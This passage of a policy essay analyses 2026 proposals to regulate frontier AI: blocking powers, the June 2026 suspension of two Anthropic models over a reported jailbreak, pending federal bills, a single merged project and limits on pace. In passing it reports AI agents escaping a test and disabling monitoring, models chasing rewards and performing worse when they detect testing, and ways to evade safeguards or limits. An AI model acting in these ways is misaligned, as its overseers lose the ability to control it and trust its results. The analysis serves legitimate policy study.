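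Strict information security makes whistleblowing less likely because fewer people know what is happening. If only five employees know about the violation in the example, the chance that somebody reports it drops from 64% to about 10%. Staff may be least likely to expose violations at the most secret projects, so those projects most need an auditor with a legal right to enter.

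## Would a power to block models prevent dangerous outcomes?

A blocking power lets an authority refuse or suspend a model's training, use or release. It is meant to stop danger in advance, unlike a fine, which punishes a developer after it breaks a rule. The US government used such a power against Anthropic in June 2026, and several bills in Congress would make one permanent.

### What a blocking power needs

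To prevent dangerous outcomes, a regulator with the power to block models needs a rule for when to use it, a test that detects the danger, authority over the stage at which the danger arises, and the ability to act before the harm occurs.

A regulator could block models by licensing them before release or by using an emergency power to stop them once they are in use. A slow regulator holds up safe models under licensing, because unapproved models stay off the market, but leaves dangerous ones running under an emergency power, because models stay in use until somebody stops them. A licensing law that lets the developer go ahead after a deadline works like an emergency power whenever the regulator falls behind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, makes the related point that the pre-release check in one proposed federal framework would be binding only to the extent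 that the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

### Dangers that arise before release

Most proposals put the check at public release, which is too late for some dangers. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, uses it internally, and releases it in September. A check in September can stop customers from misusing the model, but it can't undo an escape during a test in May, like the one at OpenAI, or recover weights that a spy copied in June.

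In a hypothetical case, half of a model's risk comes from public use, 30% from internal use and 20% from theft before release. A test detects 80% of dangers, and the regulator acts in time in 90% of those cases. A check at release then removes 36% of the risk (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Extending the same check to internal use raises this to about 58%.

Refusing a release does not prevent theft, the remaining fifth, because the weights stay on the same servers and are as easy to steal as before. A power to block models protects the weights only if it can stop a company from training the model until the company's security is good enough.

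The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Those limits leave out the stage of development that inspired the bill. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so an order that relied on those reports could come two weeks late. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, about a seventh of OpenAI's daily revenue.

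### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. Late that day it disabled both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

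The reported reason was a jailbreak. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking ability, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

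The Commerce Department relied on export law. One provision lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Another lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department had sent such letters before, for instance about chips going to China, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, or remote access to one as an export. In three published opinions from 2009 to 2014, it had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

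The department loosened the order in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place until the department ended the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The suspension lasted 18 days.

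Washington can get a leading model switched off within hours, but outsiders cannot tell whether the 18-day pause made anyone safer. The department did not publish the order when it issued it. Just Security urged it to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Mayer Brown's account, dated the day the order ended, mentions no test that the models had failed and no repair that would satisfy the government. If other models shared the weakness, an attacker could have switched to one of them the same evening. If they did not, the pause may have given Anthropic time to fix the flaw.

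### What changed for other developers

Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models to customers everywhere, but one of them still changed its plans. On 26 June this developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners known to officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The executive order of 2 June could explain the decision by itself, but seeing a competitor lose its best models overnight may also have influenced the company.

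That process became the voluntary framework in August. Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This overstates the legal position, because a developer may decline the review. But it may well be right in practice, since a company that declines knows that the Commerce Department can send it an export letter and that the courts have not yet ruled on whether such letters are legal.

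### Who would decide under the pending proposals

Three bills in Congress would replace this improvised power with a permanent one. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would both allow models to be blocked and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

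| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At which stage | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Assessments by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Development and release (July version) | When a risk is "imminent" (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Reviews by independent organisations | Before release | The model waits for approval |
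| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against federal standards | Tests before internal use and before release | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The department's own case, which the judge assesses afresh | Release or use | After a court has ruled |

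The *FRONTIER Act* is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same limits as California's law. The definition covers storing and developing a model as well as releasing it, so it can include harm from internal use. Unlike the state laws, the July text also counts any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt.

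The July text of the bill has two weaknesses. It lets the regulator raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so a suspension power that relies on it could miss a frontier model. The bill also accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $200 billion to the public would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

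Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is a full licensing law. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that in October Schiff argued for federal rules with the same reasoning found in the race models. A licence eases the race to release because every covered company has to wait. But under this bill the wait begins only when a company wants to release a model, so the licence doesn't restrict the months of internal use before that.

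The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the right stage, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with roughly five frontier developers to test, the government could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three but see its eighteen-month delay as its biggest problem. About the same amount of time passed between Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, and this draft.

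The delay also weakens the bill's emergency powers. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but for a year and a half there might be no evaluators in the companies to tell the secretary when one was needed. Without them, the government would have to rely on incident reports, whatever developers volunteered, and tips like the one it acted on in June.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts they will be hard to pass even after Democrats take over Congress in January, because legislation moves slowly and President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. California could act sooner. Wiblin says the state's recommendations include a power to order an emergency shutdown, and the legislature, which would have to adopt them, returns on 7 December.

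### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The draft it circulated in Congress in the autumn is consistent with its experience, since it had just lost two models to an order with none of those qualities.

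Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, which means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

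The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

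The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model, and stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim himself says it has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

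Anthropic has since changed its position. Its head of federal affairs promised to revise the language on state law. On 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, with tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block training as well as deployment under certain conditions, and let states set stricter rules. Amodei called the proposal "an early outline", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). It sets out principles but lacks the October draft's detail on how a blocking power would work.

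### The two cases of 2026 under each proposal

The Hugging Face breach and the June jailbreak make useful tests, because one arose before release and the other after it.

The MONITOR Act's licence would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was not asking to release the model. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have prevented it. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' forbidden activity in May, and an on-site evaluator with the authority to demand answers could have asked about it six weeks before the attack. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could in principle apply to a model still being tested, but both require an imminent risk of very large harm. The evidence visible in May was a note in a software store and an unexpected internet connection, which would have been unlikely to persuade a judge that 50 deaths were imminent.

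The jailbreak is different, because researchers found it in models that Anthropic's customers were already using. A pre-release licence would have helped only if it could be revoked. An emergency order under the SAFE AI Act could have worked as quickly as the June letter did, with clearer legal authority. Under Anthropic's draft, both models would have stayed online while the department made its case, and the department would probably have lost if other models really had the same weakness.

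A power to block models only when catastrophe is imminent therefore suits sudden, obvious dangers but is poorly suited to warning signs, which take little effort to act on and are easy to dispute.

### False alarms

Critics of blocking powers worry most about safe models that a regulator blocks by mistake. In a made-up example, regulators test 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, so the regulators block 4 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and let 1 dangerous model through. If each wrongful block costs the public $1 billion, the power is worth having only if the dangerous models it stops would have done an average of more than $4.75 billion of damage each.

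Court review can correct many of these mistakes, but it also makes new ones. Suppose a court unblocks 16 of the 19 safe models and, by mistake, 1 of the 4 dangerous ones. The review saves $16 billion. That is more than the damage if the dangerous model would have done $1 billion of harm, the limit in the bills, but far less than the damage if it would have caused a catastrophe. A judge who had to weigh both kinds of error could demand less proof as the possible harm grew. Anthropic's draft mentions only the harm of blocking, which encourages the judge to demand more proof.

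Timing matters as much as the standard of proof. A model that stays online until a court rules may cause harm before the ruling. If an official can suspend it at once and a court must confirm the order within, say, two weeks, a wrongful block costs the developer two weeks of sales. Immediate suspension with prompt court review seems better for models that could do great damage quickly. The SAFE AI Act could produce a similar arrangement. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill's sponsors promise both "targeted emergency authority" and due process.

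### Use against a disfavoured company

The June order looked suspicious to some observers because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February it had banned the company from the Pentagon and labelled it a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that Commerce's reasons for singling out Anthropic's models were unclear, which led some people to suspect targeting. The suspicion is unproven, but when an order's text is secret and no test is published, the government cannot refute such a suspicion and the company cannot show that it has complied.

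Another weakness is that complaints can come from competitors. If one company's report of a flaw can get another company's models taken off the market, companies have a reason to look for flaws in each other's products and report them directly to the government. Some of that would improve safety, but it would also reward exaggeration.

Anthropic's draft protects well against this kind of abuse because it has narrow triggers and judges who don't answer to the president. But the draft doesn't protect against the opposite abuse, in which an administration declines to block a model made by a company it favours, because nobody else could step in. The three bills in Congress leave states more room to act, which would also lead to more wrongful blocks. If three authorities each had an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly blocking a model, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a year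 would be 27%.

A simpler safeguard would be to require that an order apply to every model with the same flaw. The government could then not single out one company for a flaw that others share. It would also think harder before acting, since acting on a weak case would mean switching off several companies' products at once.

### Delay and rivals

Requiring a blocking order to cover every developer with the same flaw also partly answers the complaint that blocking helps competitors, because no American rival gains. Unlike a common cap, a suspension of only one developer helps its rivals and teaches companies to hide their flaws.

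Foreign rivals might still catch up while American models are blocked. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules. That risk depends on how long the blocks last. Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, so an 18-day suspension takes away less than a tenth of the American lead, even if Chinese developers aren't delayed at all. A licensing system that held every model for half a year would pose a greater risk, especially if it also stopped companies from using their models internally. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips at the same time, so that American companies can wait without losing their lead.

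Licensing may also protect the largest developers, which can best afford an approval process, from new domestic competitors. The most sweeping proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would license the companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, and that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. A start-up that reached $1 billion would therefore need Congress's approval to stay in business, which invites the favouritism that critics fear.

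### Tests that cannot show a model is safe

The hardest objection to answer is that regulators lack a test good enough to justify either blocking or allowing a model. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but finding nothing doesn't show that it is safe. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks will miss this behavior about 90% of the time. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do harm about 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, assuming the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

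Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they act as they do.

One reply is that regulators approve medicines without proving them safe. They ask the manufacturer for evidence that the risk is acceptable, and they can withdraw the drug later. For AI, this means making approval temporary, monitoring the model in use, and keeping the power to suspend it. That approach would have suited the June case, in which the weakness was found only after customers had the models. But it works poorly for the worst outcomes, because the first failure in use may be the catastrophe. For those, a licence's value depends on the precautions it requires, such as secure servers and working monitors. Inspectors can check these more reliably than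 they can check whether a model is disposed to cause harm.

Withdrawing a model also works only if the company can still turn it off. OpenAI has reported that AI agents inside the company disabled monitoring, so this can't be taken for granted. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut their models down. The California recommendations go further and call for a shutdown mechanism that a company's own AI systems cannot compromise. Regulators could test the mechanism with surprise drills. But it would work only on computers the developer controls, so a stolen or published copy of the model would keep running after a withdrawal order.

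## Would a single project or a shared limit on pace work better?

Audits, fines and blocking powers are meant to make competing developers more careful while the race continues. Two other proposals would change the race itself, one by merging the Western developers into a single project and the other by limiting how fast any of them may advance.

### What a merger would change

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and rules might already have been slowing the companies it replaced. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, for example because rivals will look for faults in their models.

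A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up American development and lengthen the American lead, which the project could use to work on safety. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the project down by blockading Taiwan. A large project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if its purpose was to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to halt development when a halt was most needed.

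Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of ability in 12 months and Chinese developers in 19. If the American developers merge and reach it in month 9 instead, and China doesn't react, their lead grows from 7 months to 10. The merged project has no more time in total before China reaches that level in month 19, but it can spend more of that time studying a model close to the dangerous level. If China merges its developers too and they reach it in month 14, the American lead shrinks to 5 months.

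Forethought mainly objects that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government than several companies could. A small group might use the project to seize permanent control, for instance by training models to be secretly loyal to them. A charter could limit the project, but the project might become powerful enough to ignore it.

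The weight of this objection depends on how likely other disasters are. Forethought's researchers put the risk from models with harmful aims below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. If the risk is 50%, a merger that cuts it by a fifth removes ten percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the same merger removes only one point, and a small rise in the chance of a coup would cancel the gain.

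### Can rules restrain separate companies?

The case against merging Western AI projects depends on competition between them being tolerable. Forethought calls it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between these projects. But it also says it could be wrong about this, because good regulation is hard, especially in such a young field.

The note's one example of a suitable rule is that a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. When a reader asked what other regulations the authors had in mind, one of them admitted not having thought about it much and listed "the usual stuff", such as computing thresholds, required tests, transparency and security requirements, and perhaps licensing above some level of risk.

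Two years later, the laws of California and the EU contain versions of everything on that list except licensing, but none of these laws limits the pace of development. Governments have therefore shown that they can regulate several companies, but not that they can stop those companies from racing each other.

That doesn't make a merger the better choice, because a government that can't write a sound rule for three companies may not be able to design a safe monopoly either. Forethought points out that good versions of both options depend on the US government doing a good job.

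### One failure or one success

Some people who favour a merger argue that the number of projects matters even if nobody races, because each project adds another chance that someone builds a system that escapes human control. If attack is easier than defence, one such system could be disastrous for everyone, so they want as few attempts as possible, with a careful inspection after each.

One of the note's authors replied that a single good project could also save the rest. It might find and share a reliable way to align its models (make them pursue their developers' intended aims), or prove to everyone that ordinary training methods are dangerous.

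Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable method. With five projects, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%, but the chance that all five do is only 1%. If one success protects everybody, five projects are much better than a single project with a 40% chance. If one failure ruins everybody, they are much worse. (A merged project with everyone's staff and chips might do better than 40%.)

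Regulation could get most of the benefit of having five projects by holding every developer back until one had a working method, and then making that developer share it. This is far more than any current law attempts. The regulator would have to recognise a working method, and the company would have to give its rivals something very valuable.

A supporter of merging objected that rules this strict amount to centralisation, because one authority decides who may train what. But an authority that can only refuse permission doesn't own the models and can't use them to take power. This difference matters because concentrated power is the main objection to a merger.

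### One body to train, many companies to build

An intermediate proposal would let a single body carry out pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The body would also test the models for safety, then share models almost as good as the best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A stricter version would ban the body from all other activities, including political lobbying. Western developers would no longer race to pretrain larger models, and customers could still choose among products.

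Much of a model's ability now comes from training after pretraining, so companies that received the same base model could keep racing through reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o1 scored 142.5. To prevent that race, the central body would have to control large reinforcement learning runs too, and would then be doing most of what a frontier developer does.

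### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
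- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman, Hassabis and xAI founder Elon Musk agreed with him. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

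President Trump dismissed the idea two days later. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, WLRN reports. In the race models, a limit that binds every rival can leave each company better off, which might be why they want one. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

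Agreement among the chief executives did not remove the pressure to compete. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards (Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026)). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and has since cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

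### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit lies, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

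Amodei's proposal of the same day relies on law instead of an agreement between companies. Besides the power to block models, it includes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the authority in charge could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period on itself and has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

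Outsiders can't easily check this restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches still believes that some delay occurred, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

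Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representative Greg Casar went further in his response to Amodei, calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams).

### What a limit would have to measure

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a yardstick based partly on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports its logarithm, the pretraining loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's test data. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

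If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that did the mathematics, and would be about 2.0 at the next step. Small differences in measurement could therefore decide whether a model is over the limit. Pachocki admits that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o and o1 show. A limit on loss alone would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kaplan would combine measures including ability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period.

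Each possible limit has its own weakness:

| What the limit restricts | What a regulator must measure | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Prediction of a common, secret set of texts | Leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later |
| Training computation | Operations used in all stages of training | Find methods that need less computation |
| Ability | Scores on a range of tests | Train the model to do badly on those tests |
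| Rate of progress | Change in ability over a fixed period | Report a high starting score, or hold back results |
| Use of a new model in research | Which models researchers and their agents use, and for what | Call capability research safety research |

Developers usually benefit when their models score well on tests, but a limit on pace gives them a reason to make their models look weak. A model can add to this problem by performing worse when it detects a test. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested.

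A limit on the rate of progress is the hardest to enforce. METR investigated Anthropic with unusually deep access and estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a law allowed 1.5 times the earlier rate, regulators could not tell from that estimate whether Anthropic was complying. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks a limit on the rate of progress is necessary but doesn't know a good way to set one, according to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*.

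The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares a cap on the pace of AI development with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. This comparison weakens the case for an agreement with China most, because at an American company an evaluator with an employee's access could read the records of what each model did.

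### Why a waiting period is easier to enforce

A regulator can impose a waiting period without measuring intelligence precisely, and the wait slows development most when development is fastest. If each generation of models takes nine months to build, a 90-day wait extends that to about twelve months and cuts the number of generations per year by a quarter. If AI does most of the research and a generation takes one month, the same wait extends that to four months and cuts the number by three quarters. These figures assume that work on the next generation stops during the wait. Developers could continue that work using older models, so the real effect would be smaller.

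A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, but it doesn't limit how much better each one is than the last. Developers could also avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. If it applied only to improvements of 10% or more, ten steps of 9% would more than double a model's ability without triggering it. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that went through a wait.

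A wait could also reduce the American lead over China. Three months is almost half of the current lead of six to seven months, and every generation would bring another wait. Chinese developers might gain less than this suggests, because they learn from American models. The New Indian Express describes a model of the AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a trailing country sprints while the leader pauses. In that model, the trailing country stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but having fewer chips does not stop it.

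### What rivals may lawfully agree

American competition law makes a voluntary limit risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as one of these.

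Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently because the danger is much larger, but a company could face years of litigation and the risk of triple damages before finding out.

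The legal risk depends on the form of the arrangement. If OpenAI decided on its own to stop at a loss of 0.70, there would be no agreement to challenge. If each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who could trigger a pause, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct pact but could still be challenged. A direct pact with inspections and penalties would be the riskiest, even though those features would make it work.

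Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research than to agree on pace. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would treat developers very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. A statute on joint research offers partial protection. But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of a lawsuit may discourage even joint safety tests and information sharing.

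A law that imposed the limit would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. New guidelines from the federal competition authorities would help less, since state attorneys general could still sue. Altman and Brockman's agreement between companies therefore faces a legal obstacle that Amodei's proposed statute would largely avoid. A merger would also face a legal obstacle, because competition law restricts monopolies.

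### Would a limit protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules will crush start-ups that can't afford them. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting them (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

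His reply is partly right. A limit that binds only the most capable models lets followers catch up, which a cartel of leaders would not want. But a follower that reaches a fixed limit can't overtake the leaders, so they keep the advantage of having existing customers. The leaders also save money if none of them has to train a larger model. So competition authorities should watch prices while a limit is in force, and the limit should not cover prices, customers or products below it.

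### What each option needs

| Option | What it needs beyond ordinary regulation | When it does better |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the developers | Government support for a monopoly, and controls that the project can't escape | One failure anywhere could ruin everyone, rules can't restrain separate companies, and China doesn't speed up |
| One body trains, many companies build | Authority over pretraining and large reinforcement learning runs | Most of the danger comes from the shared base model |
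| Agreement between companies on a limit | A common measure, mutual inspection and protection from competition law | All the leaders fear a disaster and would keep a promise that they could check |
| Limit set by law | A measure or waiting period, and inspectors inside each developer | Safety research needs time, and uncovered rivals are far behind or also slow down |

Ordinary regulation works better than a single project or a shared limit on pace when developers already know which precaution is missing. OpenAI had monitoring software that might have stopped the Hugging Face breach, but did not run it on the tests in question. A rule requiring such monitoring would have addressed that failure without slowing the whole industry or giving one project control of the technology. A slower pace is more useful against dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent, provided developers use the extra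 time to look for a solution.
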